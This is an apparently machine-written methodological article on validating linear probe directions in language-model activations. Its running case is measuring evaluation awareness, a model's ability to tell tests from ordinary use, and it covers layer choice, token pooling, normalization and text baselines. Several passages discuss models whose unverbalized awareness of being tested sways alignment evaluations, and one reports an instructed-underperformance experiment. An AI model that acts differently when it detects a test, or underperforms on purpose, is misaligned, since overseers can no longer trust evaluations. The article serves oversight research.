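# Checking Probe Directions Across a Model's Inputs Before Using Them as Measurements

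## What it means to measure with a direction in a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, which revise these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the lists at a token's position and earlier positions to compute an update, which it adds to that token's list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the list of numbers in the residual stream at one layer and one token position while the model processes one input. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, so a 100-token prompt produces 8,000 activations, each thousands of numbers long.

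Nobody can interpret those numbers by looking at them. But a list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per entry, so researchers can measure how far it lies along a given direction. Suppose they record activations on many true and false statements, and find that the true ones lie further along some fixed direction. How far a new activation lies along that direction is then a candidate measure of whether the model treats a statement as true. Researchers have used the same method for refusal, sentiment, and whether a prompt looks like a test. The method is appealing because the measurement comes from inside the model, so it is available even when the model's text doesn't address the question. But the method doesn't include the checks needed to establish whether the direction measures the intended property.

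### From activations to a reading

Finding a direction starts with a contrast set, which is two groups of inputs that ideally differ only in the property of interest. There are two common ways to compute the direction from this set.

One is to train a linear probe. Logistic regression, the usual choice, predicts the label as

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The product w · h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Training adjusts w and b until the predictions fit the labels, and w then serves as the direction.

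The other way needs no training. Write μ⁺ for the average activation of one group and μ⁻ for the average of the other. The difference of means is

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions even on clean data. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) describe a hypothetical case in which truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not perpendicular to it. Logistic regression finds the boundary with the widest margin, which tilts w away from the unrelated feature. The tilted w separates the two groups well, but it points slightly away from the truth direction. The difference of means points along the truth direction if the unrelated feature has the same average in both groups.

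Either way, projection turns an activation into a reading:

r = (h · v) / |v|

where |v| is the length of v. The reading is the distance from the origin to the activation's shadow on the line through v.

A toy model with two numbers per activation is enough to follow the whole procedure. Say three test prompts give the activations (3, 1), (4, 3) and (5, 2), and three ordinary prompts give (1, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 0). The averages are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so v = (3, 1), with length √10, about 3.16. Six new prompts then give these readings:

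| New prompt | Activation h | h · v | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | (3, 2) | 11 | 3.48 |
| Test B | (2, 3) | 9 | 2.85 |
| Test C | (1, 2) | 5 | 1.58 |
| Ordinary D | (2, 0) | 6 | 1.90 |
| Ordinary E | (1, 1) | 4 | 1.26 |
| Ordinary F | (0, 3) | 3 | 0.95 |

AUROC, the usual score, is the share of test–ordinary pairs in which the test prompt has the higher reading, with ties counting half. A and B have higher readings than all three ordinary prompts, and C has a higher reading than E and F but a lower one than D. The test prompt is therefore higher in eight of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. Reversing the sign of v would give 0.11, and a direction unrelated to the label would score near 0.5 given enough prompts. Doubling every reading or adding 100 to each would leave the AUROC at 0.89, because it depends only on the order of the readings.

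### Why researchers expect directions to carry concepts

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes the linear representation hypothesis as the idea that models encode high-level concepts as linear directions in activation space. Networks are not guaranteed to do this. The evidence that they do includes the success of linear probes and an older finding, recounted in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025), that the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" roughly equals the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen".

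*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a simple formal version, in which an activation is a sum of concept vectors:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Under this hypothesis, the reading is the sum of (cᵢ · v) / |v| over all the concepts present. Even if the hypothesis holds exactly and v points exactly along the concept of interest, every other concept that is not perpendicular to v also contributes to the reading. The reading can therefore change when the concept of interest does not.

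There are theoretical reasons to expect linear structure. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) shows in a simple mathematical model that linear representations are promoted by next-token prediction together with the kinds of solutions that gradient descent, the standard training method, tends to find. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-layer transformer trained on text in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so tracking which kind of text it is processing helps the model predict what comes next. The network first memorized individual facts and only much later separated true from false along a line. Both papers add supporting experiments on pretrained language models. They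 make it plausible that truth directions exist, but they don't show that the direction obtained from a given contrast set is one.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For instance, if a version treated a representation and a stretched copy of it as the same, the absolute size of a reading would have no meaning. A concept also may not have a single direction. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point to work showing that some features need more than one dimension, and to an experiment that found over 800 mutually perpendicular vectors for writing code.

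In an early and careful test, Marks and Tegmark looked for truth directions in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They wrote simple statements about cities, number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary, negated some of them, and recorded the models' activations. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") classified over 95% of the Spanish vocabulary statements correctly. This is impressive transfer, because the two sets share neither topic nor sentence structure. But the probes might have been detecting probable text instead of truth. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes on nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings. These did worse than chance on some of the true/false sets, especially where true statements are improbable as text.

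The same paper also reports cases where a direction from one set of statements does not fit another. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false "larger than" statements separated along the opposite direction from "smaller than" statements, so a direction from one set would score the other set's true statements as false and its false statements as true. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two sets shared a direction. At one layer of the smaller model, statements about cities and their negations separated along nearly perpendicular directions. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a second feature, something like "these two words belong together", correlates positively with truth in statements such as "Paris is in France" and negatively in negations such as "Paris is not in France". They also acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed".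 These problems are not specific to the models tested, which are now old.

### Four claims that one score may seem to support

Papers that report a high AUROC often then describe what the model "represents" or "knows". Such descriptions can express at least four different claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | What it says | Checks that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable here | A linear rule recovers the label from activations on inputs like these | Score on held-out inputs, compared with the floor that arbitrary directions and surface features reach |
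| Same meaning elsewhere | The direction tracks the same property on inputs unlike the contrast set | Transfer to new data, wordings, problem types and stages of a conversation, with rival properties varied separately |
| Meaningful size | A higher reading stands for more of the property, by a comparable amount wherever it occurs | A fixed layer, token position and scale; graded inputs; inputs on which the property stays constant while other things change |
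| Used by the model | Later computation depends on the quantity | Steering, patching and other interventions |

Decodability is the easiest property to establish. Nguyen and colleagues built directions for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use, in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The direction they kept reached an AUROC of 0.816 on a standard set of testing and deployment prompts. Random directions reached 0.517, prompt length alone 0.584, and a count of special characters 0.598. The margin is real but slightly inflated, because they chose the layer by its score on the same prompts.

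Such a margin does not protect against a subtler cue that runs through all the available data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises this worry based on experiments with a smaller Llama model. Benchmark questions have a characteristic layout that real user requests mostly lack. A probe that responds to layout will therefore separate tests from ordinary use, and it will keep doing so on the next benchmark because the layout is the same. Testing the probe on benchmark questions rewritten as casual requests, and on casual requests rewritten as benchmark questions, can expose this mistake, which more data of the same kind cannot.

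AUROC depends only on the order of the readings, so it can't show whether their size tracks the degree of the property. That evidence has to come from inputs that vary the property by degrees. For example, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, changed only the dose of a painkiller in a prompt and found that the readings of emotion directions changed with it.

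Whether a model uses a direction is a causal question, and *Don't Ask* (2026) repeats the standard warning that high probe accuracy cannot settle it. Marks and Tegmark's interventions show that directions with similar accuracy can differ widely in their causal effects. They added truth directions to activations on false statements and measured how far the model's answer moved toward "true", on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, with statements about cities and their negations as the contrast set, the difference of means scored 0.85 and logistic regression 0.33, although the two classified the test statements about equally well. A direction can also change the model's answers about truth without being a truth direction. A difference of means taken from likely and unlikely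 text scored 0.70 despite classifying truth poorly, possibly because probability and truth correlate at 0.95 among the test statements.

Nguyen and colleagues got the opposite result. They instructed their model to underperform on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with their evaluation-awareness directions recovered less than 5% of that gap, or about two percentage points, while adding a suffix to the prompt about being in deployment recovered 83%. They tried only four steering strengths, so this is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the quantity. But the experiment didn't show that these directions, which score well, play a role in the model's behavior.

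Philosophers have drawn a similar division. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for counting an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy corresponds to decodability, and use corresponds to use by the model. Uniformity, which the paper treats as a matter of degree, is close to having the same meaning elsewhere. Researchers could use a uniform representation to discover a model's beliefs in domains where they have no labels. Coherence constrains the size of readings, because readings on related statements must fit together. For example, the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one.

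### Detectors and measurements

The number of these claims a team needs to establish depends on how it will use the direction. A detector only has to sort the inputs it will be run on. If test prompts in some stream of traffic always have a certain layout, a direction that responds to that layout will work as a test detector until the layout changes. A measurement has to meet more requirements, because someone will compare its values across inputs or models and interpret the differences. Its values must mean the same thing across those inputs or models, and usually their size must be meaningful too. If the direction is supposed to measure a variable in the model's own computation, and not just a property of the prompt, the team also needs evidence that the model uses it.

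In the toy example, suppose that a long set of instructions placed before each of the six prompts shifts every activation by (2, 0), for reasons unrelated to testing. Every reading rises by 1.90. The order within the new set is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.89. But ordinary prompt E now reads 3.16, higher than test B did without the instructions. Anyone comparing readings across the two conditions would conclude that the model represents E as more test-like than B, a real test. A detector with a fixed threshold of 2.2, which sorted five of the original six prompts correctly, would now label all six as tests.

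Comparing models is harder still. Two models have different activation spaces, so researchers build a separate direction in each, and the raw readings share no unit. Researchers usually compare AUROCs instead. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) describes how studies of evaluation awareness report this score for each model, compare it across models and correlate it with parameter count. It finds that the score varies more with the wording of the contrast prompts than with the model. An AUROC depends on the direction, the inputs and the model together, so treating it as a trait of the model requires an argument that the direction and the inputs do not matter.

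### What is at stake with evaluation awareness

Developers test models before release partly to predict how they will behave afterwards, and the prediction fails if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. OpenAI writes that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Only some of this awareness appears in a model's written reasoning. In the system card (a developer's published report on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading as "significant, and not always verbalized". This is why people want to measure evaluation awareness from a model's activations.

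Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, uses three directions in the model's activations to compare transcripts from safety audits with transcripts from real use. The first direction comes from a single pair of prompts, one describing an AI being tested through a simulated conversation and the other an AI simply having a conversation. The second contrasts prompts that indicate monitoring with prompts that indicate none. The third contrasts prompts about an agent that behaves differently when observed with prompts about one that behaves the same whether or not it is observed. For each transcript, Anthropic sampled 300 tokens from the model's own turns, took the highest reading on each direction and averaged the three. It then computed the AUROC, which is the probability that a transcript from a safety audit scores higher than one from real use. As a second method,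 it asked the model at the end of each transcript how likely the transcript was to be a synthetic evaluation.

The probes and the model's own ratings both separated fully simulated audits from real use best, but they disagreed elsewhere. The probes could not distinguish audits adapted from real coding sessions from the sessions themselves, while the ratings did better. The ratings failed instead on invented scenarios in a real coding environment. Anthropic attributes the disagreement to the real transcripts used for comparison. The adapted audits were compared with original sessions that Sonnet 5 had not written, and the invented scenarios with internal coding sessions that it had. The probes scored the sessions Sonnet 5 had not written as more test-like than the ones it had, while the ratings ranked them in the opposite order.

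None of those sessions was a test, so something other than the presence of a test moved the readings. Text written by another model may make Sonnet 5 treat its situation as artificial, or the directions may respond to unfamiliar text as such. An AUROC cannot distinguish these explanations, and a high-scoring comparison group would by itself push the probes' result for adapted audits down toward chance. This matters because the probes give the clearest support for the card's practical conclusion that building audits from real transcripts makes them more realistic. The card also finds Sonnet 5 about as aware as Mythos 5 by the probes but less aware by the ratings, and all the difficulties above apply to that comparison too. Anthropic cautions that "probes may encode spurious concepts".

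Laboratories have since added other instruments. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) relies on a tool that translates activations into sentences. On a long simulated conversation that never mentioned graders, the tool produced phrases such as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". Directions are still used, however. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (November 2026) tests ten of them. Four come from differences between evaluation and deployment prompts, and six were trained on passages where a model's reasoning mentions being tested. The paper builds all ten on a base model and then applies them to a different one, the "model organism" of the title, so interpreting the scores also requires assuming that a direction means the same thing in both models.

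## Fixing the layer, the token position and the scale of the reading

Projection gives one reading per activation, and even a short prompt produces thousands of activations. Researchers have to decide which activations to use, how to combine them and in what units to report the result. To see how much such decisions matter, Noël wrote 12 implementations of one published method for scoring evaluation awareness. All 12 fit the published description but differed in details such as which layers they searched, whether they skipped whitespace tokens, whether they cut long prompts short and how they encoded line breaks. In an experiment that crossed implementation with model, framing and test items, implementation was the largest single source of variance in the score, at 27.5% of the total, roughly ten times the model's share. The exact figure depends on the variants Noël chose and on the four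 small models tested, all from one family, but a careful team could make any of these implementation choices without mentioning them.

Small details in how data is handled can change the sign of a result. During the same project, Windows-style line endings remained in the text after it was saved to a CSV file and read back. They changed how the text split into tokens, which flipped the sign of a headline result. Noël also found that two released score files from the studies it reanalyzed had the layer and item axes swapped relative to the other files. The sign of a published relationship with model size depends on which orientation the researchers intended.

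The remedy is to write the choices down before computing any score on the test data, in enough detail that another team would run the same computation. Noël's entry for token handling is a good example. It specifies averaging over the prompt tokens, dropping the opening marker and whitespace-only tokens, using LF line endings, and not truncating. Writing the choices down first stops a team from trying several variants and keeping the one that scores best, though the choices themselves may still be bad.

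### The contrast, its sign and the range of inputs

The entry for the contrast should contain the full text of both groups, including the chat template and whether the framing goes in the system message or the user's turn. A label such as "evaluation awareness" is not enough. Nguyen and colleagues built two directions from one dataset of questions about testing and deployment. The first subtracts activations on deployment prompts from activations on testing prompts, and the second subtracts activations on wrong answers from activations on right ones. The second had the highest AUROC of all their directions, 0.829, but it contrasts correct with incorrect answers about testing rather than tests with ordinary use.

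The team should also record the sign of the reading. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), a higher reading means that a prompt looks more like deployment, the reverse of the convention in most related work. Some studies ignore the sign and report the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5|, which counts a perfectly reversed direction as a success. That is reasonable for testing whether the activations contain the information at all, but a measurement needs a fixed sign, so the team should set it on the contrast set and keep it.

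The range of inputs is the topics, formats, lengths, languages and stages of a conversation that the claim is supposed to cover. Heidari and colleagues tested their directions on prompts from an honesty benchmark and on English messages from real users, after filtering out refusals and system messages, so their AUROCs describe that comparison. Stating the range in advance also determines where the data for the remaining choices should come from.

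### Which tokens to read

Let r₁, …, r_T be the readings at the T tokens of a prompt. These are the common ways to turn them into one number, all of which *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) defines side by side:

| Rule | Reading of the prompt | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | r_T | Only this position can draw on the whole prompt | Relies on one activation, which also reflects what the model is about to write |
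| Mean | (r₁ + … + r_T) / T | Uses every token equally | Dilutes a cue that appears in only a few tokens |
| Maximum | Largest r_t | Catches a brief, strong cue | Sensitive to outliers, and tends to rise with length |
| Largest rolling mean | Highest average over any k consecutive tokens | Catches a short passage but smooths out single-token spikes | Someone has to choose k |

Averaging the readings gives the same number as averaging the activations and then projecting the average, because projection is linear. With the maximum, the order of these steps can change the result, so "max pooling" can mean two different computations. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* takes the largest reading. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the largest value of each activation entry across all tokens, which produces a composite activation that may not resemble the activation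 at any token.

No single rule for choosing or pooling tokens works best in every case. When *Measuring Concept Content* looked for environmental, social and governance content in sentences, the last token worked best for the environmental task and max pooling for the other two. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) tried averaging over the last five or ten tokens, or over the question alone. These rules often matched the last token in the middle layers on one dataset but were less stable on another. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict which tasks a model prefers. In Gemma-3-27B, three token positions at the boundary between the user's turn and the model's reply scored within 0.01 of each other, while an average over the task's own tokens did visibly worse. The team used held-out data to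 pick the position and chose a different one for each of its two models.

Sometimes averaging adds nothing except an effect of length. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that are identical until a final "Yes" or "No". The activation at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the two prompts produce identical activations everywhere but at the end. If d is the difference at the last token and the prompt has L tokens, the difference between the two averages is

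(0 + 0 + … + d) / L = d / L

This held almost exactly in the cached activations, where the averaged and last-token differences had a cosine similarity of 0.99999. But dividing by L gives long claims less weight than short ones, and L varied about tenfold across the datasets. In one check with shuffled labels, where the score should have been 0.5, the average score was 0.474 with mean pooling and 0.498 at the last token. None of that paper's conclusions depended on the choice between mean pooling and the last token.

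In other cases, the choice of layer or token position decides whether a direction appears to work. Heidari and colleagues built directions from 16 pairs of prompts in each of six open models and read them at the last token. In Nemotron3-49B, the AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in nearly all the others. When they averaged readings over all prompt tokens instead, the layers from the middle onward did separate the two groups, but in reverse, with an AUROC of about 0.3. A threshold and orientation calibrated on two other benchmarks gave below-chance accuracy, so the sign of the separation depended on the benchmark. They suggest that this model's later training may have spread the signal across more tokens, but didn't test this. A detector for that one benchmark could flip the sign and reach an AUROC of about 0.7, but a reading whose sign changes between benchmarks can't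 serve as a measurement.

It also matters whether researchers fit the direction at the same token positions where they later read it. Nguyen and colleagues fitted their right-versus-wrong direction on activations at the answer token, but they read new prompts by averaging over every token. This assumes that the direction means the same thing in the middle of a user's message as at an answer. If their description is literal, they also took the training activations from each layer "prior to the residual connection" and the test activations from the residual stream, which are different vectors. *Don't Ask*, which compares a model's ratings of its own states with probe readings, shows a way to handle an unavoidable mismatch. Its main readings are an average over a whole response and a single token after a question. It adds single-token readings at the start of ordinary responses so that it can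 compare single tokens in both cases.

### Raw projection, cosine and normalization

The raw projection grows with the length of the activation. Dividing by that length gives the cosine similarity between activation and direction:

cos = (h · v) / (|h| |v|)

The cosine removes differences in activation length between layers and tokens, which may have nothing to do with the concept. But any unrelated content that lengthens h also lowers the cosine, even if it adds nothing along v. In the toy example from the previous section, the raw projection gave an AUROC of 0.89, while the cosine gives 0.56 with the same direction and six prompts. The activation for ordinary prompt D, at (2, 0), is short but points nearly along v, so its cosine of 0.95 is higher than test prompt B's 0.79.

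The cosine also depends on where the origin is. Subtracting a fixed average from every activation shifts every raw reading by the same amount and leaves their AUROC unchanged, but it changes the cosines because it changes the angles. In the toy calculation, first subtracting the midpoint between the two contrast groups, (2.5, 1.5), changes the cosine's AUROC to 0.78. A paper that reports cosines should therefore state what, if anything, was subtracted from the activations.

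For most measurements, a raw projection at a fixed layer and position, put on a common scale afterwards, is easier to interpret:

z = (r − m) / s

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of readings on a fixed reference set. The choice of that set can change the apparent size of an effect. *Don't Ask* reports how far a rating question moves a reading, in standard deviations of the readings taken without the question. Readings taken after the question typically had a fifth of that standard deviation, so the same movement would look about five times as large if they were the reference set.

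A different kind of normalization changes the direction itself. A few entries of an activation can be far larger than the rest. In the Gemma 3 models, one entry accounts for a large share of the variance. Suppose, for example, that such an entry has a standard deviation of 100 and is unrelated to the concept, while a useful entry has a standard deviation of 1 and differs by 1 between the groups. With 20 independent responses per group, chance alone would typically make the large entry's average differ between the groups by about 32 (100 × √(2/20)). The difference of means then gives the large entry 32 times the weight of the useful one, and since its values are also 100 times more variable, the reading is almost pure noise.

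*Don't Ask* avoids this by dividing each entry of the difference by that entry's variance within the groups:

vᵢ ∝ (μ⁺ᵢ − μ⁻ᵢ) / ½(Var⁺ᵢ + Var⁻ᵢ)

In the made-up case, the division reduces the weight of the huge entry from 32 to 0.003. The paper plots the separation at every layer with and without the division. Without it, the separation collapsed or changed sign over whole ranges of layers in the affected models. The fix was necessary for all the Gemma directions and for one of the four concepts in Qwen 2.5 7B. The division ignores correlations between entries, so it corrects for extreme variances but does not guarantee the right direction. Anyone who sees a sudden reversal at some layer should check for such an entry before attributing the reversal to the concept.

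### Why the best layer looks better than it is

Researchers usually compute a direction at every layer and report the layer with the highest score. Each score is the layer's true value plus error from the particular test items, so picking the maximum favors layers whose errors happen to be positive.

If a direction has a true AUROC of 0.5 at every layer and a team tests it on 200 prompts of each kind, the measured AUROC at one layer has a standard deviation of about 0.029. The highest of 4 independent measurements is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the true value, and the highest of 45 is about 2.2 above it. The best layer would therefore score about 0.53 with 4 measurements or 0.56 with 45, without containing any information. Neighboring layers have similar activations, so 80 layers count as far fewer than 80 independent measurements. A 2025 study by Chaudhary and colleagues found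 that evaluation-awareness scores rise with model size across 15 models. Noël estimated that each model in that study had between 4 and 44.5 effectively independent layers. Selection alone could account for 30% of the reported score in the median case. Scores still rose with model size after subtracting that part, which lowered the correlation only from 0.600 to 0.561.

For each of six directions, Nguyen and colleagues searched 80 layers and chose the one that scored best on the test prompts. They applied their random control only at that layer, so they compared the best of 80 tries with a single try. Their margin over the control is far too large for layer selection to explain, but a smaller margin could have come entirely from layer selection.

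Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the inflation directly in models trained on recordings of brain activity. They chose a layer ŝ by its score on validation data and compared its test score M with the best test score at any layer:

π = maxₛ M(s) − M(ŝ)

The penalty π was 0.034 on average and reached 0.191. In 9 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, choosing the layer on the test data reversed the answer to whether an inner layer beat the output layer. By definition π is never negative, so only its size is informative. It was small in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), ranging from 0.001 to 0.019 across tasks. That paper probes twelve evenly spaced layers in every model. Its preliminary runs used every fourth layer, which is a serious flaw in any comparison across model sizes because deeper models got more chances to reach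 a high maximum score.

### When the curve is nearly flat

If many layers score almost the same, the highest score may be fairly accurate while the layer that achieves it is close to arbitrary. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used a model's hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether the code it was about to write would pass its tests. The table shows the cross-validated AUROC at eight layers and how often each layer scored highest when Di Cicco repeated the selection on 50 random splits of the data.

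| Layer | AUROC | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.877 | 13 |
| 30 | 0.878 | 16 |
| 31 | 0.876 | 4 |
| 32 | 0.876 | 3 |
| 33 | 0.877 | 8 |
| 34 | 0.875 | 2 |
| 35 | 0.873 | 2 |
| 36 | 0.873 | 2 |

Every layer in the search was selected at least twice, and the most frequent choice was selected less than a third of the time, so it would be a mistake to call layer 30 the place where the model represents code correctness. The search began at layer 29 of 36, and layer 29 was the second most frequent choice, so an earlier layer that Di Cicco did not record might do as well or better. The same warning applies to *Don't Ask*, which searched only the middle 60% of the layers for most directions. Two of its 32 selected layers are at the upper edge of the search window.

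*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) reported that the peak, the layer where evaluation awareness is easiest to read, moves from late layers in smaller models to early layers in larger ones. Noël resampled the test items and recomputed the peak each time. The peak moved across 26% of the layers in the median case and up to 83%, and the number of different layers that ranked first ranged from 1 to 11 across cases. Single peaks this unstable can't establish that the depth shifts with model size, though Noël acknowledges that it may.

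Simple rules about depth don't solve the problem. Noël at first recommended ignoring the first and last layers because they behave differently from the rest. The recommendation came from the same results it was meant to improve, so Noël tested it on new framings after fixing the expected sign of the effect. The estimated change in how reliably the score distinguished models ranged from −0.283 to +0.244, which is compatible with a large harm or a large benefit, and Noël withdrew the rule. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found that the last layer was never the best in GPT-2 Small and BERT, two small, old models. But the best layer was often the first or second, which the paper attributes to cues in individual words. If a direction works best in an early layer, that is a reason to suspect it responds to vocabulary.

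### Choosing a layer on separate data

The test score is free of selection bias if the test items play no part in the choice. When data are plentiful, the simplest way to ensure this is to choose on the contrast set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule precise enough to copy. The rule selects the earliest layer with the highest AUROC in five-fold cross-validation on the training data, with both members of each contrast pair kept in the same fold. Choosing the earliest layer settles ties without a judgment call.

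When data are scarce, nested cross-validation lets every item serve in both roles, though never at the same time. Di Cicco's version works as follows:

1. Set aside 20% of the items as a test set.
2. Split the remaining 80% into five parts. For each layer, train on four parts and score on the fifth, rotating through all five.
3. Choose the layer with the best average, and retrain on the whole 80%.
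4. Score once on the 20%, then repeat everything with a new random split.

The average test AUROC over 50 splits was 0.881. This measures the performance of the whole procedure, including its unstable choice of layer, not of any single layer.

The data used to choose a probe's settings, such as its layer, should match the claim made about the probe. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on textbook-style medical text and tested them on other styles of writing. The average gap in AUROC between styles was 0.095 when each style had its own best layer, 0.080 with the single layer that did best on average across all styles, and 0.160 with a layer chosen on textbook text alone. Only the last figure estimates how the probe would do on a style that wasn't available when the layer was chosen.

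A team that looked at the results before choosing its settings can still disclose this, so that readers can treat the analysis as exploratory. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) chose settings on two random seeds and scored them on a third, but also states that it picked the setting for its main analysis after examining the full sweep.

### Reporting a layer profile

A profile shows the score at every layer, with an uncertainty band and the floor computed by the same procedure. Heidari and colleagues plot AUROC against relative depth, with bands over ten resampled test sets, and show random directions in a matching plot. Their profiles show patterns that a table of best layers would hide. For example, the signal in Nemotron3-49B is confined to early layers, and AUROC falls below chance at several layers in the Olmo models.

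To compare layers, the analyst should resample the items and recompute every layer on each resample. The same difficult items affect every layer, so the difference between two layers is often more certain than their separate bands suggest. The resamples also give the share in which each layer scores highest, which Noël recommends reporting instead of a single peak. If the profile is flat, one sentence is enough to report it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that from three-eighths of the way through each model upward, AUROC varies by at most 0.04 between layers. A conclusion that holds throughout such a plateau doesn't depend on which of its layers the team chose.

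### A direction belongs to its layer

The usual profile uses a separately fitted direction at each layer. These directions can differ greatly, so a flat profile doesn't show that one direction works at all the layers it covers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) examined 493 combinations of concept and model, comparing the directions at the start and end of the range of layers in which the concept takes shape. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.285 and was below 0.5 in 91.5% of cases.

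Gilg and colleagues found that a probe could already predict preferences fairly well at layer 2 of Gemma-3-27B, with a correlation of about 0.6. But the early directions were nearly perpendicular to the late ones, and probes from early layers predicted poorly on late activations, as did late probes on early activations. From about layer 26 onward the directions agreed, and a probe from any layer in that block worked well at the others. In this model, then, it would be defensible to use a direction from layer 35 for a reading at layer 30, but not at layer 10. The layer where such a block begins has to be established for each model and concept. Even inside the block, a good reading at a layer does not show that steering will work well there. Steering worked best at layer 23, and reading at layer 32.

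Applying the direction at the other layer is a better test than computing cosine similarity. Activations vary strongly along relatively few dimensions, but cosine similarity gives equal weight to the thousands along which they barely vary. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), ordinary cosine similarity between truth probes explained 56% of the variation in how well they transferred between domains, while a version that weights dimensions by how much the test activations vary along them explained 98%.

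To compare two concepts over many layers, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) computes the cosine between their directions at each layer and then averages the cosines. Averaging each concept's directions over the layers first would mix nearly perpendicular vectors, so the two averages could look unrelated even if the concepts were closely aligned at every layer.

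## Comparing the score with surface text, shuffled labels and arbitrary directions

Once a team has fixed the layer, token position and scale, it can compute a score, but a procedure with no access to the property of interest can also score far above chance. In image models, *Probing the Probes* (2025) built probes to exploit spurious correlations, and they were nearly as accurate as standard probes. Four controls show how much of a score can be explained without the property of interest. Each keeps most of the procedure and removes one thing.

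| Control | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Text-only classifier | The language model |
| Shuffled labels | The link between the contrast prompts and their labels |
| Random direction | The contrast set |
| Untrained copy | Everything the model learned in training |

### A classifier with access only to the text

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes how to build the text-only control. Each prompt is converted to a list of TF-IDF scores, one per vocabulary word. A word's score is higher the more often it occurs in the prompt and lower the more prompts contain it. A logistic regression then predicts the label from these scores, using the same training and test folds as the probe, so the baseline differs from a logistic-regression probe only in its input.

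The result of this comparison depends heavily on the text baseline. Most studies that compare evaluation awareness across models score their directions on the same 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labeled as testing and half as deployment. Nguyen and colleagues compared their direction's score of 0.816 on this set with prompt length and a count of special characters, both of which scored below 0.6. Noël instead trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses word counts and ignores word order. With 725 features, it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts, against 0.515 with permuted labels. Words such as "choice" and "choices" pointed toward testing, and "write", "message" and "me" toward deployment. The testing prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests, so any direction that responds to format or source will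 separate them.

The word classifier's 0.993 shows only how easily surface form separates the prompts in this test set. It doesn't show that counting words beats the probe. Noël says that comparing the two scores isn't fair, since the classifier learned from labeled prompts in the test set, while the direction came from a different set of prompts.

A single weak baseline can miss a lot, so it is better to run several and compare the probe with the best one. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes for the authorship of a text, uses baselines based on short character sequences, words and word pairs, 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation, and the average input embedding. An input embedding is the vector a model assigns to a token before any layer has processed it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence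 of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and a constant guess of the most common label.

Measuring a probe's score against a surface-text baseline instead of chance can make the result much smaller. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified which of ten emotions a description expressed with 63.6% accuracy, where chance is 10%. A TF-IDF classifier reached 54.6% and a probe on the input embeddings reached 54.5%, so the model's layers added about 9 points over these baselines, compared with the probe's 54-point margin over chance. The margins are smaller in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), where a text classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 of the probes' AUROC for a Gemma model and within 0.03 to 0.08 for a Llama model.

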